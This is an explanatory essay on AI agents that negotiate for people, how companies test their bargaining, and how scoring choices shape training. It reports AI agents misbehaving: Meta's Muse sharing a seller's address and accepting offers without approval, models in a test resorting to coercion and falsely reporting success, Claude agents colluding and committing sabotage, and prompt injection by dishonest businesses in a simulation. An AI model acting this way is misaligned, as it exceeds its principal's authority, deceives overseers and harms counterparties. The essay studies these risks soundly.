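# Commercial AI negotiation and the testing of how AI agents bargain

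## Agents that bargain for people, and why conflict researchers want bargaining tested

Commercial AI negotiation is the use of AI systems to agree on prices and other terms of trade for people and firms. Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a messaging account or a way to pay. Some AI companies now test how well their models bargain, as do university researchers and people whose main worry is that powerful AI systems could one day threaten or fight one another.

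A seller would accept no less than $40 for a used keyboard, and a buyer would pay no more than $70. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $30 gap is the surplus, the total gain from the deal. The price determines how the surplus is divided but doesn't change its size. At $55, each side has a surplus share of $15. At $65, the seller gets $25 and the buyer gets $5.

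Usually neither party knows the other's reservation price, and each has a reason to hide their own. Suppose the seller guesses that the buyer could go to $90 and refuses anything under $75. The buyer leaves, and together they lose the $30 that a deal would have gained them. This is a breakdown, a negotiation that ends without a deal although a deal would have benefited both sides. If the buyer had been willing to pay only $35, ending without a deal would have been the right result. Efficiency is the fraction of the available surplus that the parties realize. If ten such pairs meet and eight of them close, efficiency is 80 percent, whatever prices they settled on. People break off good deals fairly often. Bargaining lectures on MIT OpenCourseWare cite field studies with records of every offer, including data from eBay, that found significant delay and disagreement, and also many offers to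 "split the difference".

The seller who held out for $75 was using hard bargaining, which means seeking a larger share of the surplus through extreme demands, few concessions, pressure or threats to walk away. This can win a better deal, but it can also cause negotiations to break down. A seller who invents a rival buyer to push up the price goes further and exploits the buyer. Exploitation means gaining from a counterparty's errors, ignorance or weaker model, including by deception.

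### Three kinds of agent commerce

A bargaining agent is an AI system that negotiates terms with another party on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other party, human or machine, is the counterparty. Microsoft's *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you* describes the product that several companies have in mind. This assistant would order groceries, book a flight or negotiate an apartment lease, and would deal with companies' own agents to do so.

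Much of what people call AI shopping involves no negotiation. The agent finds the right product, compares offers and pays the posted price. Marketplace, in *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), reported in November that some online retailers accept such agents while others, including Amazon, block them.

Bargaining skill starts to matter when an agent haggles with a human. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal assistant that can act on its user's accounts. Within days Muse had agreed to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace on behalf of Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells a Guardian investigation, reports that Muse settled the price and sent the buyer Robb's address. The buyer, who thought throughout that he was dealing with Robb, came to the building, waited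 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Robb knew nothing of the arrangement, and said that Muse had also accepted lowball offers without asking him. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he had left on a setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages, but he expected Muse to ask for his approval again before anyone came to the door.

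People can talk AI agents into bad deals. When an AI agent ran a small shop in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, journalists persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, as PYMNTS reported in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Firms nevertheless use agents to negotiate real contracts. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate terms with suppliers, while their owners work out how much authority to give them.

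When two AI agents negotiate, the quality of each model can directly affect the price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and colleagues on simulated retail sales. Buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2 percent more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14 percent of their profit. One buyer's agent had a budget of $500 for an iPhone but agreed to pay $900, apparently because that was a discount on the usual $1,000. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may well keep to a budget better, but the gap between strong and weak agents won't necessarily close if both improve.

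Two agents can also miss a good trade when neither is greedy. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which each side's agent estimates the value of the deal from different information. In the keyboard sale, suppose both agents aim to split the surplus equally. The seller's agent has studied the buyer's past purchases and concludes that the buyer would pay $90, so it calculates a fair price of $65, halfway between $40 and $90. The buyer's agent knows that the buyer would pay only $70, so it calculates a fair price of $55, and it has orders to pay no more than what is fair. The sale fails even though neither agent has lied or made a threat.

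### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

A bargaining evaluation is a repeatable test that has an AI model negotiate and scores the results. The tester fixes the reservation prices, lets the model negotiate many times, perhaps as buyer and then as seller, and records who got what. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale ran five leading models against one another 15,000 times. They asked which system "comes out ahead" and why. That question is about surplus share, not how often the two sides reached a deal when one was possible.

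Evaluations also differ in whether they test a capability, which is what a model can do, or a tendency (researchers often say "propensity"), which is what it does without being specifically asked. A capability test of the keyboard seller might instruct the model to get the highest price it can and measure how close it comes to $70. A tendency test would only ask it to sell the keyboard and count how often it invents a rival buyer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also uses deception as its example, treating the ability to deceive and the inclination to deceive as separate properties.

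Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* is a clear example of a tendency test. A model plays a manager whose subordinate, also a model, refuses to complete a task. The researchers record whether the manager resorts to coercion and whether it lies about the result. Nobody prompts it to do either. Anthropic's models were the only ones in the study that neither escalated to threats nor claimed a success that had not happened. The group keeps a public leaderboard and has since added newer models.

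Many scores mix capability and tendency. The models tested on *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of 2,009 high-stakes situations with several parties, including some armed conflicts, made the choice that was best for everyone in 62 percent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether a model that recommended escalation missed the better option or saw it and rejected it. Similarly, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a model may look cooperative only because it is bad at strategy, which would give false reassurance about its more capable successors. It adds that models can behave differently when they recognize a test. This is a problem for any evaluation, but I think tests of tendencies are among the most vulnerable to it.

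### Why failed bargains interest conflict researchers

Conflict researchers are interested in bargaining because of a theory about war. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), by two political scientists at UC San Diego, describes how scholars of international relations came to accept this theory from the mid-1990s. It treats war as a failure of bargaining, because some agreement must exist that both sides would prefer to fighting. The older view was that a state goes to war because it wants something worth more than what it would lose by fighting. Lake admits he was an early convert, so he has a stake in calling the change a paradigm shift, but the newer view has also replaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

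The arithmetic is the same as in the keyboard example. Say two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger country and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker, and these are their reservation prices. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is better than war for both, and the surplus is 20, the sum of the two costs of fighting that they avoid. If the stronger country's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, the range moves up to between 70 and 90 but stays the same width. More generally, Lake and Wan write that power affects who gains more in a settlement but not the probability of war.

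This is a problem for anyone designing a bargaining test, because skill at taking the larger share is separate from skill at avoiding a fight, and a test can reward the first without measuring the second. It might even reward conduct that makes a fight more likely. A country that demands 75 when the true limit is 70 makes the same mistake as the keyboard seller, with much worse consequences. The usual explanations for why states miss a settlement that would suit them both are hidden information, promises that nobody can enforce and, more doubtfully, stakes that nobody can divide. The theory also has critics, mainly scholars who doubt that leaders decide as rationally as it assumes.

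Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applied this theory to AI. It is the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organization that works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. In a preface, the Center wrote that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of such suffering. Clifton examines what he calls cooperation failures, which include destructive conflict and coercion. He expects that the losses from failed bargains may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

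A threat that someone carries out is a failed bargain in this sense. In one of Clifton's models, a target who gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Both would have been better off if the target had given in or if there had been no threat. Clifton's work already outlined the case for testing how AI systems bargain. He was not confident that they would adopt peaceful bargaining strategies by default, and he asked whether ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, would uncover a readiness to make destructive threats, or whether that would take specialized techniques.

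*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), most of whose authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, had a broader and more optimistic aim. It proposed a field of research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, in settings that included commerce, peace and pandemic preparedness. It called for training environments in which agents need cooperative abilities to succeed and researchers can measure those abilities. It also warned that some of the abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. This warning matters for every later bargaining score, because an agent that can work out what its counterparty wants can use this to find a deal that suits them both, or to find the most the counterparty would pay.

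In an early paper, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wrote that societies should test how language models handle cooperation problems before deploying them to make decisions. They collected 786 short scenarios about dividing money, rejecting unfair offers, punishing someone who broke an agreement, and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if neither does. Larger instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 tended to pick the options that look cooperative. Writing the scenarios proved harder than expected. For the prisoner's dilemma, judges approved scenarios that did not fit the game at rates as high as 0.85.

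### From product demand to less conflict

Tests of this sort had no customers, but commerce might supply some. The hope is that people and firms will want agents that bargain for them, which will give a company selling such agents its own reason to measure how they bargain. The company would publish a score, developers would change their models to do better on it, and those models or their successors would get into fewer damaging conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk was seeking that reduction in conflict when it named intervening in the design of powerful AI systems, to make them more cooperative, as one of the most promising ways to reduce the risks it works on.

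Each link in this chain can fail.

- Demand may not give a company any reason to measure bargaining. If most customers want an agent that buys at posted prices, what needs testing is search and checkout. Even where an agent does haggle, the complaints may concern something else. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, treats the Muse episode as a story about privacy and access, and a company reading that coverage would more likely test whether its agent asks for consent than whether it agreed a decent price for the keyboard.
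- A company that measures may keep the result to itself. A seller of bargaining agents has little to gain from telling rivals, or the people across the table, where its model gives way.
- A published score may change models in the wrong direction, if it rewards the larger share and counts a breakdown as a minor cost.
- Better haggling may have no bearing on conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that toy experiments with current models cannot give robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world, and a model that splits $30 sensibly has shown little about how it would answer a threat. A trait such as spite, which makes an agent more willing to pay for a fight, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, might never show up in the sale of a keyboard.

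There is still an argument for paying attention to commerce. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that the financial incentives for some of the relevant traits are strong and the prospects for regulation are limited, so the useful question may be how to reduce the risks as agents with these traits go into use. If companies are going to build agents that bargain well regardless, the standards they use to judge good bargaining matter a good deal.

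The order of events alone cannot show that commercial demand led researchers to test how AI agents bargain. Chan and colleagues were testing cooperation in 2023 without a shopping agent to sell, and a company may study bargaining out of scientific curiosity or concern about safety. Whether the testing helps is a separate question. Even if demand led to many tests, their main effect could be to produce agents that bargain harder.

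## What led AI companies to measure bargaining

If demand for bargaining agents led a company to test how its models bargain, there should be signs of it. The company might say so when it publishes the test. The people who ran the test would probably work on products, or close to them. The test would come around the time the company was building or selling an agent that haggles. If customers cared about the result, the company would have a reason to report it in the documents released with a new model, alongside the coding and mathematics scores. None of these signs proves much alone, because companies don't always give their real reasons, and outsiders have nothing to check when a company keeps its results private.

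### What people and firms wanted from agents in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, many people wanted an agent that could shop for them. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported in September that Muse was at the top of the App Store, and Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports 3 million downloads within about a week of the US release. Meta offered haggling from the start, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) lists it alongside booking and buying.

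People seem to use Muse mostly for browsing, though. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cites traffic data from HUMAN, a company that tracks automated visitors to websites. Muse averaged 72 percent of daily requests from AI agents, and 84 percent of its requests went to product and search pages. These figures don't measure how often Muse haggles, because a page request isn't a purchase and Muse's exchanges with buyers on Facebook Marketplace stay inside Meta's service, where HUMAN probably wouldn't see them. But they fit the view of some retail experts, reported by CBS News, that such agents are a "natural evolution from search". Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, wrote in October that Muse and a rival agent, Instinct, can search and evaluate, and will "eventually transact".

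Many of these users may not care much about bargaining skill. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who study markets with AI agents, treat the choice to use an agent as a trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the effort it saves. Someone who mainly wants to save effort may accept a mediocre price without asking whether the agent could have got a better one. Matt Robb objected to the lowball offers Muse accepted for his keyboard, but he is only one user and reviews technology for a living.

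Sellers also limit how much agents can haggle. Amazon blocks shopping agents, including Muse, and Mousicos reports that users have had trouble on other sites too, including eBay, where buyers and sellers haggle. Walmart, by contrast, encourages agents to visit.

Car buyers have a more direct reason to want a good negotiator. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviewed the head of CarEdge, which negotiates with dealers automatically for car buyers. A better price is a large part of what CarEdge promises, so the company has a reason to find out how well its software bargains. But dealers decide which prices to disclose and how they will communicate, and Kern asks whether they should be allowed to refuse to negotiate with a buyer's agent.

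The strongest demand for AI negotiators comes from large companies with more suppliers than their staff can negotiate with. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone all use them at scale, according to PYMNTS, and the resulting contracts are binding. Companies like these can compare what an agent obtained with what they paid the supplier last year, so they don't need an AI developer to publish a bargaining score.

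At a Mastercard event in September 2026, covered in Business Leader's *Agentic commerce*, the futurologist Magnus Lindkvist argued that trade between businesses has the most to gain from automated haggling because so many of its prices are already negotiable. But he saw only "a mild interest" among companies so far, most of which use AI as a research tool.

Mastercard's futurologists made bolder forecasts at the same event. They predicted that by 2030 agents will negotiate at scale for shoppers, and that one in ten consumers will have an AI assistant shop and pay for them, starting with routine purchases such as groceries and toiletries. Few people negotiate over such goods today, and Mastercard has an interest in the forecast because it hopes to handle the payments. Its survey covered 26,000 people in households with teenagers. Of the teenagers who use AI every week, 36 percent would happily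 let an assistant choose and pay for products, which reflects a wish for convenience more than for a tough negotiator.

In late 2026, consumers therefore mainly wanted AI to find and buy things. Demand for AI that could haggle existed but was narrower, and the firms with the most to gain from it could judge the results themselves.

### Anthropic

Anthropic found that its AI model, Claude, was bad at haggling during an experiment that wasn't designed to measure it. In 2025 the company let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office to find out how well an AI could handle complex tasks in the real world. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, restocked the shelves and, without Claude's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling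 them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the experiment's second phase by the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what the company's models can do.

Project Deal was about trade from the start. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, says the researchers were interested in how AI models "could begin to affect commercial exchange". They wanted to know how close the world is to markets with an agent on each side, and whether stronger models would have an advantage. Much as academics do when justifying a new study, they also note that economists who study negotiation between agents have tended to use imaginary goods, and they count the use of real people and real belongings among their main contributions.

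Accounts differ on which team was responsible for Project Deal. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) attributes it to the Frontier Red Team. But Anthropic's *Economic Research*, the web page of the company's economists, lists it among their work, which is better evidence. Anthropic says the economists' job is to help policymakers and the public prepare for the effects of AI. A job advertisement for the team, Anthropic's *Research Economist, Economic Research*, adds that its work informs "internal business and product decisions". That statement covers all the team's work, so it doesn't show that anyone wanted Project Deal for a product.

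One question in the Project Deal survey sounds like market research. The researchers asked participants whether they would pay for an agent like this, and 46 percent said yes. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and received $100 each to trade with, so the figure is poor evidence of what the public would pay for. The question shows that the researchers had thought about a paid service, although an economist might ask it just to learn how much people valued the service.

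The same project suggests why customers may not press for better bargaining. Participants with the weaker model got worse deals and did not notice. People who can't tell they were outbargained won't complain, so a company that waits for complaints won't learn of the problem. This is also a good reason to test, because a test may be the only way for such customers to find out.

Anthropic's interest in a product became clearer in autumn 2026. In September it published a second trading experiment, in which employees in six offices sent agents to swap books. *Project Swap* (2026), which the company files under economics, gives the aim as seeing "what works and what breaks" when agents enter a market. The researchers reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, making the experiment closer to a repeatable test than Project Deal was.

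In October the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. Colliander's Swedish account of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), lists haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and pay offers among the possible uses. It adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, with agents at the center of its strategy. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), says that as personal agents come into use, AI companies have begun to consider having them haggle with one another. The Financial Times based its account of Anthropic's plans on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

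The first experiment came before the clearest signs of a product. The cause may still have been commercial, because a company may test what it expects to sell later. But expected demand is harder to establish than sales, and it could be used to explain almost any research by a company that sells AI.

Project Deal's results also came too late to help launch a model. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and when Anthropic published the results, it described Opus 4.5 as its "then-frontier model". Of the tests AI companies have cited on a model's release day, the closest to bargaining is Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business. It scores profit, and haggling with suppliers is only one way to increase it.

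Researchers concerned with safety have since taken up the work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published in August 2026, cites Project Deal as a start in studying how agents interact. It then describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents colluded, committed sabotage and failed to coordinate. The paper's stated aim is to start a conversation about reducing such risks. Economists and safety researchers at the company can evidently use each other's results, even if a test was run for a different purpose.

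Anthropic seems to have measured bargaining mainly to study AI's economic effects, judging by the motives it gave and the team that ran the experiments. There was also demand for AI negotiation at the time, and the company may well have expected to sell agents that negotiate, which may have encouraged the work.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* describes experiments in a simulated market that the company's researchers built. Agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or home-improvement services among agents for 300 businesses, and could ask questions, negotiate and pay. Microsoft says it wants to understand how such markets might develop and to guide them toward outcomes that benefit everyone. It argues that experiments on real customers can't safely settle questions about fairness or manipulation.

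Other companies' products helped prompt Microsoft's work. As early signs of change, Microsoft names OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, which can complete purchases on websites, and three assistants for merchants, made by Shopify, Salesforce and Meta. The models in the experiments also came from other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so Microsoft couldn't use the results to advertise a new model of its own.

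Part of the project tested security. Dishonest businesses in the simulation tried to win customers with fake credentials, invented reviews and prompt injection (planting text that an agent mistakes for instructions). Any company whose agents spend other people's money needs to know whether these tricks work, even if the agents never haggle.

Microsoft also has a view about how the market should develop. Its announcement of the simulation refers readers to a paper by Microsoft researchers, "The Agentic Economy". "The Agentic Economy", which later appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues for an open market in which any agent can deal with any other. Co-author David Rothschild told Microsoft's news site that he worried about "walled gardens". He thinks very few companies hold most of people's attention online and will do everything they can to keep users on their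 own platforms, which would leave society worse off. He also hopes businesses will spend less on attracting attention and more on improving what they sell.

This argument may be right, but it would also suit Microsoft. The company doesn't run a leading online store, and open markets would let its agents into shops that other companies control. Amazon's refusal to admit Muse shows how easily a store's owner can keep out a rival's agent. Microsoft also distributes the simulation's code through Azure AI Foundry Labs, part of its cloud business, which might attract developers who want to build agents. These commercial interests in how agent markets work and who can enter them would have given Microsoft a reason to build the simulation even without customer demand for agents that bargain better.

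Microsoft, too, measured bargaining at a time of commercial demand. Its researchers took up the subject because of the prospect of commerce by AI agents, but their stated questions were about welfare, competition and security.

### Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has approached agent commerce as a problem of market design. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy" in which AI agents trade and coordinate faster than people can oversee. They classify such economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how separate they are from the human economy. On the current path, they expect a vast one to emerge on its own, closely connected to the human economy, and they warn of systemic economic risk and greater inequality.

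The paper considers auctions as one way to allocate resources fairly. An auction sets the price by fixed rules, so it could leave less room for a strong agent to out-haggle a weak one. Making bargaining skill matter less is an odd priority for a company whose main aim is to sell a skilled bargainer. The paper came out in September 2025, a year before Muse, and its purpose is to keep agent markets safe and steerable. It is evidence of interest in economic effects, but it doesn't show what Google's product teams test.

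AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers, a newsletter for online merchants, contrasts shopping tools from Amazon and OpenAI with Project Deal, where the agents negotiated the terms themselves. Amazon's assistant, Rufus, checks prices every thirty minutes and buys when the shopper's conditions are met. Another Amazon feature, Buy for Me, makes purchases on other companies' websites. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol brings catalog data from Target, Best Buy and other retailers into ChatGPT.

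Demand for these products gives OpenAI and Amazon little reason to measure haggling, because a shopper who waits for the price of a lamp to fall below $30 gets a better deal without any bargaining. Amazon has even less reason, since it runs a store and would gain little from helping shoppers' agents negotiate lower prices there. Either company might still test bargaining for another purpose, such as security or a future product.

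A commercial cause would be easiest to confirm at Meta. It sells an agent that negotiates, it owns a marketplace where people haggle, and at least one user has complained about the offers the agent accepted. It also makes an assistant for merchants, so it could one day supply the agents on both sides of a sale. But Meta's research on bargaining began long before Muse. In 2017, when the company was called Facebook, its researchers trained chatbots to haggle over books, hats and balls. They had no shopping agent to improve, so that work came more from scientific curiosity than from customer demand.

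The keyboard sale may have pushed Meta to test consent and privacy rather than bargaining. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority it already had. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*, led with the address and the unexpected visitor. If complaints like Robb's have also led Meta to test how good a price Muse gets, that would be the most direct case of demand leading to measurement.

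The evidence supports a more limited conclusion about these four companies than about Anthropic and Microsoft. Demand has not created a need for a bargaining score in the OpenAI and Amazon services described here. Google's paper shows an interest in bargaining that came from sources other than demand. Meta has the demand, but an angry customer and a popular app don't show what the company measures.

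### Other reasons to run the tests

The wish to study economic effects explains more of this work than any other motive. Anthropic and Microsoft both give it as their reason, and in both cases the people who did the work are those one would expect to study such effects. It also explains why Anthropic's researchers asked whether better agents might deepen inequality, a question that wouldn't help sell the cheaper agents.

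Security was less of a reason for Anthropic's trading experiments than for Microsoft's simulation, which included dishonest businesses. Anthropic says it didn't make the Project Deal marketplace especially competitive or adversarial, and it mentions prompt injection as a future danger.

Publicity surely affected how Anthropic described Project Deal, but it is a poor explanation for the experiment's design. The account opens with an agent buying 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, and includes another that haggles in the style of a sad cowboy. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which sells models at several prices, to show that the stronger one gets better deals. But one market would have been enough for a charming story. The researchers ran four in parallel and, in two of them, assigned the models at random so that they could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the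 person it represented.

Academic curiosity also led researchers to study how AI agents bargain. PYMNTS describes a study led from MIT Sloan, a business school, by researchers who weren't selling an AI negotiator. The study ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents to find out what makes an AI negotiator succeed. Economists such as Shahidi and colleagues were also working on the theory of markets in which AI agents bargain, and Project Deal refers to economists' theorizing as part of its background.

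These causes are also hard to tell apart because better models could have led to both the products and the tests. An agent that can hold a long conversation, remember its instructions and use a payment tool is good enough to sell and to be worth studying. When Anthropic introduced the second phase of its shop experiment, it remarked on how quickly language models were improving. If that improvement is the common cause, shopping agents and bargaining experiments would appear at about the same time even if neither had led to the other. They did appear at roughly the same time, in 2025 and 2026.

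## What a bargaining score rewards, and what training on it produces

A company that tests how its models bargain has to decide what counts as a good result. The decision matters more once developers train on the score, because training makes a model do more of whatever raises it. A seller that aims to get more than the other side will charge more and lose more deals than one that aims to get a good price, even though the two aims sound similar.

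### The scores in use

The seller's reservation price is c, the buyer's is v and the agreed price is p. For the used keyboard in the earlier example, c is $40, v is $70 and p might be $65.

- Deal rate is the number of deals divided by the number of negotiations. It ignores the price. It also counts deals that should never have happened, so a good test includes cases in which v is below c and the right result is no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the paper behind Yale's 15,000 simulated negotiations, made a third of their cases like this.
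- Own profit is p − c for the seller and v − p for the buyer, or zero if there is no deal. The keyboard seller makes $25.
- Surplus share for the seller is (p − c)/(v − c), here 25/30, or 83 percent.
- Relative gain is own profit minus the counterparty's. For the seller it is (p − c) − (v − p), here $20. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, report it under the name "seller's advantage".
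- Efficiency is, as before, the fraction of the available surplus that the parties realize. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, use a version for any number of parties, which divides the value they obtained together by the most they could have obtained.
- Efficiency discounted for delay multiplies the surplus by a factor below 1 for every extra round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the fourth round counts for 0.9³, or 73 percent, of an immediate one. The idea comes from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining by alternating offers, in which waiting costs both sides something.

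A head-to-head ranking pairs every model with every other and orders them by one of these figures or a combination of them. Bergemann and colleagues multiplied each model's average surplus share by its deal rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers, 91.7 percent, but still ranked second because it took 72.6 percent of the surplus in the deals it closed. Under this formula, a seller that goes from taking half the surplus in every negotiation to taking 70 percent in three quarters of them raises its score from 0.5 to 0.525, even though it no longer reaches a deal in the remaining quarter.

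Ranking models against one another can also reward them for refusing deals that would benefit them. Suppose a rival offers a model 20 percent of the surplus and would keep 80 percent. By refusing, the model gives up its 20 percent but denies the rival 80 percent, so it should refuse if its only aim is to finish above that rival. This incentive weakens as the number of opponents grows, because each refusal hurts only one of them.

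A seller can make more profit while closing fewer deals. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), Ahmed, Cai and colleagues at the payments company Visa had models act as merchants competing for 24 simulated customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9 percent of the sales and made $2,614. Claude Opus 4.6 won 67.8 percent but made $2,976, because it earned more on each sale. Customers who turned Opus down still bought from another merchant, whereas in a negotiation between only two parties, the surplus is lost if they fail to agree.

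### One seller, five scores

Suppose a seller has an item that is worthless to them, so c = 0. The seller names one price, p, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. The seller knows only that the buyer's value, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The buyer accepts if v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected profit is p(1 − p). Buyers who accept have values between p and 1, so they gain (1 − p)/2 on average. Multiplying by the chance of a sale gives the buyer an expected gain of (1 − p)²/2. Together they expect a surplus of (1 − p²)/2. Every buyer values the item more than the seller does, so every failed sale is a breakdown, and the most the two could gain together is 0.5 on average.

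A seller scored on profit charges 1/2, the price that maximizes p(1 − p). A seller scored on profit minus the buyer's gain maximizes p(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2, which has slope 2 − 3p, so the best price is 2/3. Total surplus and the deal rate are both highest at a price of 0.

For surplus share, the best price depends on how the tester treats failed deals. The seller's share of a completed deal is p/v. Averaged over completed deals alone, it keeps rising as p approaches 1, since the few remaining buyers pay almost everything the item is worth to them. If failed deals count as zero, the average becomes −p ln p, which peaks at a price of about 0.37. In this example, this average equals the Yale ranking's share multiplied by deal rate.

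| Score | Best price | Deals that close | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate or total surplus | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Surplus share, failed deals count as zero | 0.37 | 63% | 0.233 | 0.200 | 0.432 |
| Own profit | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Own profit minus buyer's gain | 0.67 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.278 |
| Surplus share, completed deals only | just under 1 | almost none | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

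The seller scored on relative gain earns less than the seller scored on profit, 0.222 against 0.250. It gives up some of its own profit to leave the buyer worse off, which is close to what the Center on Long-Term Risk means by spite. The average share in completed deals, reported alone, is an even worse score, because a model can do well on it by almost never selling anything.

To maximize total surplus, the seller's agent would have to give the item away. Few people would pay for an agent like that, so a company selling bargaining agents will want to measure something closer to profit. In this example, maximizing profit reduces total surplus by a quarter.

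Profit and efficiency conflict because the seller has to name one price without knowing v. A seller that could find out v would charge just under v every time, close every deal and keep nearly all the surplus. Profit scores therefore also reward working out what the buyer would pay, a skill that can increase efficiency while leaving the buyer with almost nothing.

### When both sides hide their reservation prices

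In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a sale in which neither side knows the other's reservation price. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

If the buyer and seller both wrote down their true reservation prices, v and c, they would trade whenever v is above c, and their expected gains would total 1/6. But each does better by exaggerating. A buyer who bids slightly less than the item is worth pays less in every deal that still happens, and loses only deals that were barely worth making. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12. The bid reaches the ask only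 if v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2. Across all pairs, seven in sixteen worthwhile deals fail. Expected gains drop from 1/6 to 9/64, or about 16 percent. This loss is smaller than the share of failed deals because the deals that fail are the least valuable.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved, also in 1983, that no procedure can avoid the loss entirely. Their theorem covers cases where each side's reservation price is private and nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. In these cases, trade can happen exactly when it should only if an outsider subsidizes it, one side takes part at an expected loss, or the parties reveal the truth against their own interests. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 9/64 that Chatterjee and Samuelson found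 is the best possible result.

The theorem doesn't explain every failed deal. In the tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the seller's reservation price is always below a certain figure and the buyer's is always above it, and both agents have enough information to work out that figure. Proposing that price would close every deal, so private information doesn't explain the failures in those tests.

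Now suppose every developer trains its agent to increase that agent's own profit. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, scaled so that values run from $0 to $100, two honest agents each expect to gain $8.33 per meeting. The buyer's developer then trains its agent to make as much as it can from an honest seller. The agent learns to bid two thirds of what the item is worth to the buyer, which raises the buyer's expected gain to $11.11 and lowers the seller's to $3.70. The seller's developer responds, and the buyer's developer responds to that. If they end up at the equilibrium above, each side expects to gain $7.03.

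Both are now worse off than when they started. Neither can fix this alone, because a seller who went back to being honest would get only $5.27. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the developers can end up in it even if none of them wants deals to fail.

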